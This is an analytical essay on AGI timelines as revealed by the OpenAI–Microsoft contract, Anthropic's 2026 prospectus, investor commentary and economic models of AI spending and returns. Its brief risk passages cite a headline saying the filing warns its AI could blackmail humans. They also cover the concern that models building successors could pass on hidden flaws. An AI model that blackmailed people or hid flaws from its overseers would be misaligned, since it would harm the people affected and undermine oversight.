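A contract whose terms depend on AGI is a better guide to what people believe than a date given in an interview, which an executive can freely revise. Under such a contract, one side loses money if the other declares that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's license to pre-AGI technology and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. In principle, the board could have denied its largest investor access to later technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI.

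The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. This is a strange measure of intelligence, because a very popular assistant might meet it while being unable to do most jobs. Even a machine that could do every job might not earn that much if competitors sold the same thing cheaply.

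In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

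Microsoft evidently thought the old clause was worth bargaining over. Its executives may have come to see AGI as likely before 2032. They could equally have doubted that AGI was close but feared that OpenAI would declare it anyway. A panel protects Microsoft in both cases. The fixed dates suggest that neither side wanted its most valuable rights to depend entirely on a word that experts might argue about for years.

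### What Anthropic wrote in its prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19.

Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO pitch in September, and The Straits Times published the Reuters analysis as *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Anthropic told investors to expect "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Such systems would work with one another, control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human intervention. This is close to what Amodei had described two years earlier, but the passages Reuters quoted give no year for its arrival.

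Anthropic expected AI to transform every sector "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet", according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). The prospectus also puts the value of the world's knowledge work at tens of trillions of dollars a year.

Anthropic came closest to giving a date when it discussed AI that builds AI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported that the company thought near-future models could substantially automate AI development. Anthropic listed this among its risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* explained that a model that helps build its successor could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models might appear too quickly for the company to evaluate. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom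 to the test* quotes the company on its "increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development", which is already under way.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full filing for his newsletter, thezvi, concluded that Anthropic's core strategy is to "close the loop", so that its models improve themselves, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, the business plan offered to buyers of the shares depends on the same development that the risk section warned them about.

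That section was unusually long. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* counted about 80 pages of risks out of 261 in the draft's main body, or 31 percent. In the prospectus for SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, risks took up about 38 of 277 pages, or 14 percent. Most of a rocket company's risks are unrelated to AGI, so the gap doesn't measure how differently the two managements think about AI. But the gap is too wide for standard legal caution alone to explain.

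Under American law, a company takes on more legal risk with a prospectus than with an essay. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the statutory protection for listed companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although a company may be liable if it leaves out facts and that makes the opinion misleading. Anthropic introduced its claim about industrialization and electricity with "We believe".

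Legal liability is therefore better evidence that executives believe their claims than that the claims are true. If Anthropic's executives privately thought that powerful AI was a fantasy, their lawyers would have had good reason to delete the promise of it. Liability also gives companies a reason to disclose dangers, since a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue if it occurs. The pages on losing control of AI could come from deep worry or careful lawyers. The promise of Powerful AI is better evidence of what the executives believe, because including it added legal risk.

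### What investors said they were buying

Few of the investors and analysts who commented publicly on Anthropic's offering talked about when AGI would arrive. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors said the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" and would now judge companies by what the computing achieved. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which already owned shares, praised the company's disclosures and played down the frightening ones as part of a draft. In *Anthropic's S-1, Part 2* (Parekh, 2026), Parekh discussed the filing with the chief investment officer of Lumida Wealth and began the case for the company with its growth.

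Professional analysts had a similar emphasis. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, scored the company on things like its dependence on particular suppliers and its voting structure. Cabot Wealth's investment newsletter *Anthropic's S-1* did interpret the spending plans as an all-or-nothing bet on superintelligence, but it judged that bet by the customer case studies in the prospectus. It found the case studies impressive in software and life sciences but weak in other industries.

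Valuations also moved with financial disclosures. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company showed them financial details. Anthropic's claims about what its models would one day do had not changed that week.

At least two investors besides Son have publicly tied their money to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that extrapolating the growth of compute and algorithms made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and then started a hedge fund to invest on that view. In the January 2026 essay *2026: This is AGI*, partners at the venture firm Sequoia Capital defined AGI as the ability to figure things out and pointed to METR's time horizons as the trend to bet on. All three investors gain if others come to agree with them, because their holdings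 rise in price.

Funds keep most investment memos private, and a manager who expects AGI in 2028 may prefer to talk to clients about revenue growth. Investors' public remarks show which arguments they think will persuade other people. For Anthropic's shares, those arguments were mostly about customers.

### Inside knowledge

Leaders may give early dates for AGI because they have information that outsiders lack. Labs test their models for months before releasing them, and Anthropic could see how much of its own code Claude was writing long before it published the figure. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said he had begun to speak more forcefully as the company got closer to more powerful systems.

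The record partly supports this reading. Insiders correctly expected rapid progress in programming, but they were less reliable about when it would happen. Knowing about the next model also gives them little help in predicting models three generations away, and their advantage ends once a laboratory has released a model and others have tested it.

Benjamin Moll, an economist quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), suspects that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own corner of the industry to the whole economy. He compares them to German industrialists during the 2022 gas crisis, who knew their own factories in detail but overestimated the damage to everyone else. The article also reports that the share of American businesses paying for AI tools rose by only 0.4 percentage points in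 August, to 56.1 percent, as measured by the payments company Ramp. Ramp's economist believes that, apart from coding agents, the AI labs have yet to build a product that makes most white-collar workers much more productive.

Moll's objection applies better to forecasts of growth than to forecasts of capability. Software engineers, who build AI, were also the first to adopt it. If models can automate software engineering, progress elsewhere might speed up even while most offices work as they did before. But the date of AGI in the full sense also depends on all the other occupations, which AI labs have no special knowledge of.

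### Sales talk

An executive who needs tens of billions of dollars has an obvious motive to describe the product as the most important in history. The description may still be true, but the motive makes it less informative. Suppose a laboratory head has a 90 percent chance of saying AGI is near if it is, and a 60 percent chance of saying so if it isn't. The statement is then only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, a figure called the likelihood ratio. A forecaster who had put the chance of AGI within five years at 30 percent should raise it to 39 percent. Similar statements from three rivals would add much less, because the same motive alone would lead all of them to make the claim.

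Warnings about AI can also serve as sales talk. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing charge that Anthropic practices "doom marketing", presenting its products as frighteningly powerful. The company invited the charge in June when, three days after announcing its draft prospectus, it published an essay on self-improving AI that included a call for a possible industry-wide slowdown.

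In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of capability improvements. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A delay that short would matter so much only if those capabilities were fairly close, so the essay implies a rough forecast. Amodei made this argument while asking investors and competitors to accept slower improvement in the technology he sells.

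How much this should count depends on what he gave up by making the request. Ten days later, Anthropic released what it called its best model yet. It released two more models on November 9, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) noted, and set the terms of its share sale the next day. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company gives up little by making such an offer if it expects its rivals to refuse.

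Amodei has also asked for binding regulation modeled on the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs, which would constrain Anthropic even if its rivals disliked it. Critics answer that strict rules tend to protect established companies from newcomers. On the day of the listing he went further, promising that the company would pace both training and deployment for as long as safety required, whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

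Shareholders could do little to stop him. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares opened at $111.50. They either did not expect a slowdown or thought the company would do well despite one.

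Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 on safety grounds, and called even a 10 percent risk of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade "unacceptable". If he were using such warnings to attract investors, postponing a share sale would be a poor way to benefit from them, because it forgoes capital. But other companies were postponing theirs that autumn because markets were volatile, so he may have had commercial reasons too.

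The view that these statements are sales talk explains the size of the promises and the timing of some of the warnings. It is a weaker explanation for the requests for regulation and for the claims that lawyers left in a prospectus. Many of the statements look like sincere beliefs that are also good for business, though sincere forecasts could still be wrong by several years.

### Coordination

A prediction can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and ten funds could each supply $1 billion. If all ten join, each gets back $3 billion. If any stays out, the run fails and the funds that joined lose their money. A fund that cares only about its average return should join if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other nine will. A famous founder who announces that AGI is two years away may raise each fund's estimate of that chance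 from 20 to 50 percent without revealing anything about AI, because every fund knows the others heard the announcement too.

Anthropic's 2023 deck fits this pattern. The company needed investment to build the model that would justify it, and the claim that nobody would catch up with the leaders gave investors a reason not to wait. Anthropic went on to build far stronger models. By contrast, Musk's deadlines passed even though xAI had raised and spent billions. More money can bring a date forward only if a lack of money was the main obstacle to AI progress.

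Investors can also coordinate without believing in AGI. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. All six supply AI computing or the chips for it, so they only need to believe that Anthropic will keep attracting customers.

Amodei's September essay tries to coordinate a slowdown among AI labs. No lab wants to slow down alone, just as no fund in the example wants to invest alone, and a public appeal lets each lab see that the others have heard it. The Straits Times reported that his counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the call. If all the labs acted on it, powerful AI would arrive later than their leaders had predicted. Forecasters who copy the leaders' dates should therefore check whether those dates depend on the appeal failing.

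### Is AGI too vague to refute?

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers an explanation of how such promises survive. Ordinary hype concerns a product that will soon work or fail, so expectations rise quickly and often end in disappointment. He uses "deep hype" for the promise that a technology will transform civilization at some indefinite time in the future. Since nobody has settled what AGI is, when it will come, what it will be used for or what it will be worth, almost no present event can show that the promise was false.

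A vague promise also appeals to more people. A company that promises general intelligence can attract people who hope for cures, military power or cheaper customer service, and it can change its emphasis if one of these disappoints. A drug company that promises insulin has to produce insulin, and will find it hard to recover if it fails. Belsunces Gonçalves treats venture capital as central because it funds possibilities long before there are profits. In his account, imagined futures attract investment, which then makes those futures more believable.

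AI companies now have results to show investors as well as promises. Models can complete far longer tasks than they could three years ago, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026. These results are a good answer to the claim that investors bought only a story, but they don't establish that AGI is near, since a company can grow very fast by selling programming tools. The 2023 investors made a fortune whether or not the pitch deck was right about automating the economy, because they bought in at a valuation of about $4 billion and the company was worth more than $1 trillion at the offer price.

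The argument also overstates how vague the claims are. Musk gave a definition and a deadline, and the deadline passed. The period Anthropic gave the White House ends in early 2027. Outsiders could check parts of even the undated description in its prospectus, such as the ability to run for weeks without help. METR's longest measurement is at least 16 hours of skilled human work. Reaching two working weeks would take a little over two doublings, or about nine months at a doubling every four months. That would still be at a 50 percent success rate, which is far too low for an unsupervised system.

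Belsunces Gonçalves's argument about what happens after a prediction fails is better supported. Musk's two-year deadline expired in April 2026, and in June investors bought $75 billion of shares in SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. They were also paying for rockets and satellites, so the sale doesn't prove that they forgave the forecast. But there is little sign that missing a date has cost any of these leaders money, and an executive who loses nothing by predicting too early a date has little reason to predict a later one next time.

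## How much is automating labor worth to an investor?

An investor who believes AGI may arrive soon still has to estimate what its owners would earn. AI companies usually start from the value of the work people do now, which is enormous. The amount that could reach shareholders depends on how much of that work AI takes over, what customers pay for it, and how long investors have to wait.

### What the companies count

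An addressable market is the revenue a company would earn if it captured all the demand it could conceivably serve. SpaceX claimed in its *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus for its June share sale, to have found the largest such market "in human history", at $28.5 trillion.

| Part of SpaceX's addressable market | $ billions |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | 22,700 |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 |
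| AI subscriptions for consumers | 760 |
| Digital advertising | 600 |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | 1,610 |
| Space | 370 |

SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. That revenue was about one dollar for every $8,000 of the AI market the company claimed it could address. SpaceX warned investors not to rely too heavily on its estimates of market size, and *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called such figures in prospectuses "notoriously optimistic".

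According to Cabot Wealth, Anthropic wrote that the work of knowledge workers "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025", though it didn't call this figure an addressable market. That is about a third of world GDP, which Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion. Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as making these workers more productive, a more modest aim than replacing them.

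Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* compares how companies estimate their market opportunity. Snowflake, a data company, multiplies the number of potential customers by what each could spend on its products. Airbnb's 2020 estimate of $3.4 trillion covered spending on lodging and travel experiences, whoever sold them. Anthropic counted the value of the work itself, although no employer would switch to software that cost as much as the work it replaced.

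Neither figure is a revenue forecast, because both leave out the date, the price and the competition. They also can't be added together, because SpaceX and Anthropic hope to sell to many of the same employers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate it would earn $68 billion a year, or 0.17 percent of $40 trillion. That leaves plenty of room to grow, but an investor can't infer from it whether sales will double or rise a hundredfold.

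### From the value of work to revenue

If AI takes over 10 percent of knowledge work, or four hours of every forty-hour week, it does work worth $4 trillion a year at 2025 values. If AI sellers can charge 20 percent of that value, they collect $800 billion a year. Both percentages are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Share of work automated | Sellers get 5% | Sellers get 20% | Sellers get 50% |
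|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 billion | $160 billion | $400 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion | $800 billion | $2 trillion |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $10 trillion |

The customer case studies in Anthropic's prospectus give some idea of the first percentage. PayPal's sales staff saved 45 minutes a week, about 2 percent of their time. Lawyers using a product from Legora saved 4.3 hours of work they could not bill to clients, close to the 10 percent in the example. At Salesforce, output per software developer rose 151 percent in a year. Anthropic chose these cases to attract investors, so the typical customer has probably gained less.

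In the example, an employer would pay $2,000 a year for AI that does a tenth of the work of an employee whose work is worth $100,000 a year. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026) puts large firms' existing software spending at roughly $1,000 to $3,500 per employee. The price is therefore conceivable, but a firm would have to spend about as much on AI as on all the software it already buys. Cabot Wealth reports that Accenture, a consulting firm that works with Anthropic, capped its spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, or about $350 a year, though staff can exceed the cap by charging the cost to a particular internal budget.

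### What the data centers have to earn

The best-known estimate of the revenue AI needs is from JPMorgan analysts, who wrote in November 2025 that a 10 percent return on their "modeled AI investments through 2030" would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). The figure appears to come from an analysis that a team led by Tarek Hamid published the same day, described in Bloomberg's *AI's $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). JPMorgan equated this revenue to $35 a month from every iPhone user, although most of the money would presumably come from employers. Aliaga, who works for the bank's asset management arm, thinks that much revenue may be feasible but calls it "a high bar".

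The $800 billion in the example exceeds the required $650 billion by about a fifth, but that requirement may be too low. A 10 percent return on $5 trillion is $500 billion, so revenue of $650 billion leaves only $150 billion a year for electricity, staff and the replacement of old chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates imply that about two-thirds of the money buys computing equipment. If that equipment lasts six years and the buildings last twenty, the owners need about $970 billion a year, before running costs, to recover their money and earn 10 percent. They would need less if the chips stayed useful for longer.

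By June 2026, JPMorgan had raised its estimate of AI investment through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported. If the required revenue rises in proportion, it goes from $650 billion to about $700 billion. Only money from final customers should count toward this total, because otherwise some of it would be counted twice. When an employer pays Anthropic and Anthropic uses part of that money to pay Amazon for computing, both companies report that part as revenue.

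An investor's return also depends on when demand arrives. JPMorgan's analysts said their biggest fear was a repeat of the telecom boom, when companies laid fiber-optic cable faster than revenue grew to pay for it. Demand that arrives five years late can ruin the original owners even if it eventually exceeds their forecasts.

Shareholders in a single laboratory may be expecting it to earn much of the industry's revenue. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40 to 50 percent. At the offer price in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. Scaled up in proportion, the required revenue would be $540–700 billion, or most of the $800 billion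 in the example. Buyers at that price must either expect AI to take over more work, customers to pay more for it, or rapid growth to continue well after 2030, or accept a lower return.

### What a delay costs

The calculation changes if the investor is betting on AGI itself. Suppose investors spend $1 trillion today on a business that will be worth $20 trillion if AGI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. At a discount rate of 15 percent, $1 trillion has to grow to about $2 trillion in five years. That is 10 percent of the payoff, so investors break even on average if the chance of AGI arriving by then is 10 percent. Over ten years, the money has to grow to about $4 trillion, which raises the break-even probability to 20 percent.

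| Discount rate | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 15 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 34% |
| 15% | 10% | 20% | 41% | 82% |
| 25% | 15% | 47% | Never breaks even | Never breaks even |

At a 15 percent annual discount rate, a laboratory head who persuades investors that AGI is five years away instead of ten halves the probability of success they need to justify investing, even if they remain just as doubtful that AGI will arrive at all. At the same rate, a payoff more than about 21 years away would not justify the investment even if it were certain.

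The payoff of $20 trillion is a demanding assumption. If profits grow by 5 percent a year and investors require a 15 percent return, a business worth $20 trillion has to make about $2 trillion a year in profit. That is two and a half times the revenue in the $800 billion example. Sellers could make that much if AI did half of all knowledge work, they charged 20 percent of the work's value, and half of their revenue was profit.

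If the data centers would still bring in $500 billion, in today's money, from ordinary customers without AGI, the break-even probability falls to about 5 percent for a five-year wait and 11 percent for a ten-year wait. It rises if investors have to keep paying while they wait. If they spend $1 trillion at the start of every year until AGI arrives, and nothing else offsets the cost, they need a probability of 39 percent to break even on a five-year wait. With a ten-year wait, they would lose money even if AGI were certain. Real investors could limit their losses by stopping payments if progress disappointed them.

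### Who would capture the gains

Competition could leave most of the gains with customers, because rivals that soon match a new model can cut prices almost to the cost of serving customers. PIMCO, a large bond investor, describes AI models as a business with enormous training costs where "differentiation is fleeting". The usual reply is that very few companies can afford to train the best models, so they don't have to cut prices that far. PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin, about 44 percent in the second quarter, supports this. But the margin doesn't cover the full cost of developing the next model. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the next, even though revenue grew by 47 percent. PitchBook calculated that a gross margin below 35 percent would cut the company's fair value by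 at least 70 percent.

Suppliers take a large share of the money before the laboratories' shareholders receive anything. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mint reports that Anthropic can't cancel most of its agreements for computing capacity, however little it uses. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A year of those payments would be more than four times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI business. But either side can end that agreement on 90 days' notice, and a supplier whose main customer fails is left with expensive chips.

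Open models put further pressure on prices. Any company with suitable chips can download one, run it and sell access for little more than the cost of computing. A laboratory that keeps its model private can charge extra only for what its model does better. That extra amount may still be large, because small differences in reliability add up over long tasks. If a task has a hundred steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of the tasks, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 90 percent. The owners of chips and data centers can profit from both open and private models.

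Automation could also reduce the value of the work it replaces. The $40 trillion reflects today's wages. Suppose a company pays $50 an hour for a task and AI begins to do it for $20. Workers who need the income may offer to do it for $30, and then no AI company can charge more than $30, rather than the $50 that today's wages imply. But customers buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. If the price of legal advice halves and people buy three times as much, total spending on it rises by half. Workers whose skills complement AI could also earn more. Nobody knows whether these gains would outweigh the fall in prices across all knowledge work.

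Governments may tax part of the payoff, especially if shrinking payrolls reduce their wage tax revenue. A 30 percent tax on the payoff would raise the break-even probability for a five-year wait from 10 to 14 percent. But if investors could also deduct the whole $1 trillion at once from other profits, the government would in effect pay 30 percent of the cost and take 30 percent of the payoff, and the break-even probability would stay at 10 percent. Amazon or Microsoft could use such a deduction immediately, while a laboratory without profits would have to wait until it had some.

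Slow adoption mainly delays investors' returns. Companies have to reorganize work, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes before they can save much labor, and the small savings at PayPal suggest that many have barely started. The best counterevidence is that Anthropic's revenue rose thirteenfold in a year, which means at least some customers have adopted AI very quickly.

Data center owners must pay lenders out of their income before shareholders get anything. JPMorgan expects debt to finance $4.1 trillion of the $5.5 trillion investment. At an illustrative interest rate of 6 percent, lenders would receive about $250 billion a year. If the investment earned 10 percent overall, shareholders would make about 22 percent on their $1.4 trillion. If it earned 4 percent, the income wouldn't cover the interest. Debt therefore makes shares in the owners more like a bet on AGI.

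### How large the gains might be

Economists also disagree about how much there is to divide. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity (the output from a given amount of labor and capital) by about 0.7 percent. That is the total over ten years, so it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year. His estimate comes from multiplying three numbers:

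20% of work exposed to AI × 23% of that work profitable to automate within ten years × 15% cost saving = 0.7%

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that widespread use of generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, making productivity about 16 percent higher by the end. Their figure exceeds lower estimates mainly because they expected AI to take over more work and save more on each task, and expected displaced workers to find other productive jobs. They also measured output per worker, which rises when companies invest in more equipment, but this explains only a little of the difference.

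Acemoglu's formula multiplies its inputs together, so higher inputs can raise the result a lot. If AI could affect half of all work, companies automated half of that, and the saving was 30 percent, the formula would give 7.5 percent instead of 0.7 percent. He took his cost savings from experiments with early AI tools, and the share of work worth automating from a study of computer vision. Today's models can do much more, so his inputs may be out of date, although adoption could still be as slow as he assumed. He also left out the possibility that AI would speed up scientific discovery, which accounts for much of what AI leaders promise. AGI could affect nearly all cognitive work, so his numbers would no longer apply.

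Anthropic cited a more optimistic estimate from the research firm IDC of a $22.5 trillion cumulative economic impact by 2031, and added that the impact could be even greater. Spread over the six years from 2026, that is $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of world GDP. The $22.5 trillion is a total over several years, so it isn't comparable with the $40 trillion, which is the value of a single year's work.

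Goldman Sachs has also estimated that the gains in the United States would be worth $8 trillion in present value to the owners of capital, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion (Fortune, 2025). The $8 trillion exceeds the $5 trillion construction bill, but it would be shared among the owners of every company that uses AI to cut its costs. A bank that needs fewer clerks would receive part of it without owning any AI chips. Goldman's analysts were also reassured that AI investment was below 1 percent of US GDP, compared with 2 to 5 percent in earlier technology booms. Wachter and Wachter's forecast for the five largest builders in 2026 is already 2.4 percent.

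If Acemoglu's estimate is right, JPMorgan's $650 billion of revenue is still possible, but the $2 trillion of annual profit behind a $20 trillion business almost certainly isn't. Applied to the whole world economy, his productivity gain of 0.7 percent is about $830 billion a year. AI companies could collect more revenue than that, because part of it would replace wages that employers already pay. If AI does $100 of work for $95, the seller receives $95 even though the customer saves only $5. But customers' savings and the sellers' profits beyond an ordinary return on capital both have to come out of the productivity gain.

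An investor can accept Acemoglu's estimate as the most likely outcome and still bet on AGI. At a 15 percent discount rate, the $1 trillion bet breaks even if the chance of AGI within five years is 10 percent. An investor who puts that chance at 15 percent should therefore take the bet, even with an 85 percent chance of losing the money.

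## What does the level of spending show about investors' beliefs?

An investor can use a bet's probability, payoff and date to calculate whether to make it, so an economist who sees the bet can work backwards to infer what the investor must believe. Economists call this revealed preference. It is appealing for studying AI investment because a company loses money if it builds data centers that nobody needs, whereas an executive who gives a wrong date for AGI in an interview loses very little. But the inference depends on why companies spend, and they may have reasons that have little to do with AGI.

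Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72, studied spending by the five big infrastructure builders. They calculated that AI equipment would have to become about 2.7 times more productive for the spending through 2027 to be worthwhile.

### From spending to productivity

The argument starts from diminishing returns. A cloud company uses its first chips for the most profitable work, so each further batch earns less. It should keep buying until the next dollar of equipment just covers its cost. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15 percent a year and equipment that loses 25 percent of its value a year, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year after running costs.

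In their model, output depends on productivity and capital:

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

If companies bought 2.7 times as much equipment while productivity stayed the same, the last dollar of equipment would earn only 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents it loses in value. If productivity also rose 2.7-fold, the last dollar would earn 40 cents again. The amount of equipment a company wants is therefore proportional to productivity, and growth in equipment shows how much the company thinks productivity has risen.

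Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year, in which the five companies' $155 billion of capital expenditure just replaced what had worn out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies started with

155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital

From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, including the forecasts for the last two years. Call the jump in productivity X. In the first year, the companies replace a quarter of the old capital and expand the total to X times its old size. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger total. As a multiple of the original $620 billion, this spending comes to

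0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X = 1.75X − 0.75

Setting that equal to the spending gives

X = (2,452/620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69

The companies end up with about $1,670 billion of capital. Only about $1,050 billion of the spending goes into expansion, and the other $1,400 billion replaces worn-out equipment.

If the required return stays constant, it drops out of the calculation, so a lower figure than 15 percent would not alone change the result. In a June interview (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics*, 2026), Jessica Wachter compared the result with a typical productivity increase of about 5 percent. She stressed that the jump applies only to AI capital. In the model, the AI sector starts at about 3 percent of the economy.

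### How firm is the number?

About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion falls in 2026 and 2027, so the result relied heavily on forecasts. The 2026 forecast has held up so far. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent more than $515 billion that year by the end of September. For 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of $1,163 billion for the big cloud companies, somewhat above the figure Wachter and Wachter used.

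Putting other inputs into the same formula gives these results:

| Assumption | Implied jump in productivity |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.7 times |
| $795 billion in 2026 and $1,163 billion in 2027 | 2.8 times |
| $795 billion in both years | 2.5 times |
| xAI and the companies that rent out chips included | 2.9 times |
| Capital loses 15 percent of its value a year, not 25 | 2.2 times |
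| Required return falls from 15 to 10 percent during the boom | 2.2 times |
| Half of 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued unchanged | 4.4 times |

Wachter and Wachter themselves calculated the case with slower depreciation, which accounts for buildings and power lines outlasting chips. They think the required return has, if anything, risen, which would make the implied jump larger.

The estimate depends most on how much 2022 spending counts as AI. If that amount was smaller, AI spending has grown faster since, and companies must believe in a larger jump in productivity in a smaller business. The evidence therefore supports the view that companies believe AI capital has become a few times more productive, but it doesn't support an estimate precise to a decimal place.

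### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then ask what would happen if more jumps of the same size followed. They assume a 50 percent chance of a jump in 2029 and an independent 50 percent chance of a jump in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
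| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

The probability-weighted average addition to GDP is about 26 percent. Only the 5.4 percent in the moderate scenario comes from the spending data. The rest comes from the 50-50 odds, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. The 58 percent growth figure is an assumption, and the spending data don't show that tech companies are betting on it.

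Even 5.4 percent is far more than Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7 percent productivity gain over ten years, although the two aren't quite comparable, because GDP also rises when companies install more equipment. The model leaves out any benefit that other industries get from cheaper AI, which would make the gain larger.

In the moderate scenario, once the companies have the equipment they want, they only have to replace it. Their spending settles at $441 billion a year, 60 percent below the 2027 estimate, which would be bad for chip sellers. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that people would see this outcome as a disappointment. But a deep cut in spending after 2027 would not show that the companies had been wrong to invest, since it could simply mean that they had the equipment they wanted.

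The "singularity" scenario is also more modest than its name suggests. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's description of powerful AI into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump. Reaching it would take about three further jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario. If something like AGI is that valuable, the spending through 2027 could make sense without it.

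### A jump that has happened, or one that might

This reading depends on the assumption that companies are catching up with a jump that has already happened. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies spending in 2024–2027 do not expect further jumps to become more likely from 2028. They call this assumption unrealistic and acknowledge that if some of the spending anticipates later jumps, the jump that has already happened must be smaller.

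A company that sees a chance of a jump next year wants to have extra equipment ready for it. In the model, if companies had expected a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size throughout the period, the jump that had already happened would only need to be about 1.9 times.

In the extreme case, productivity hasn't risen at all, and the companies are buying only because of what might happen. Each of the following beliefs would make them want 2.7 times as much capital:

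| Chance of a jump | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Certain, because it has already happened | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 4.9 times |
| 20% | 13.5 times |
| 6.5% | 60 times |

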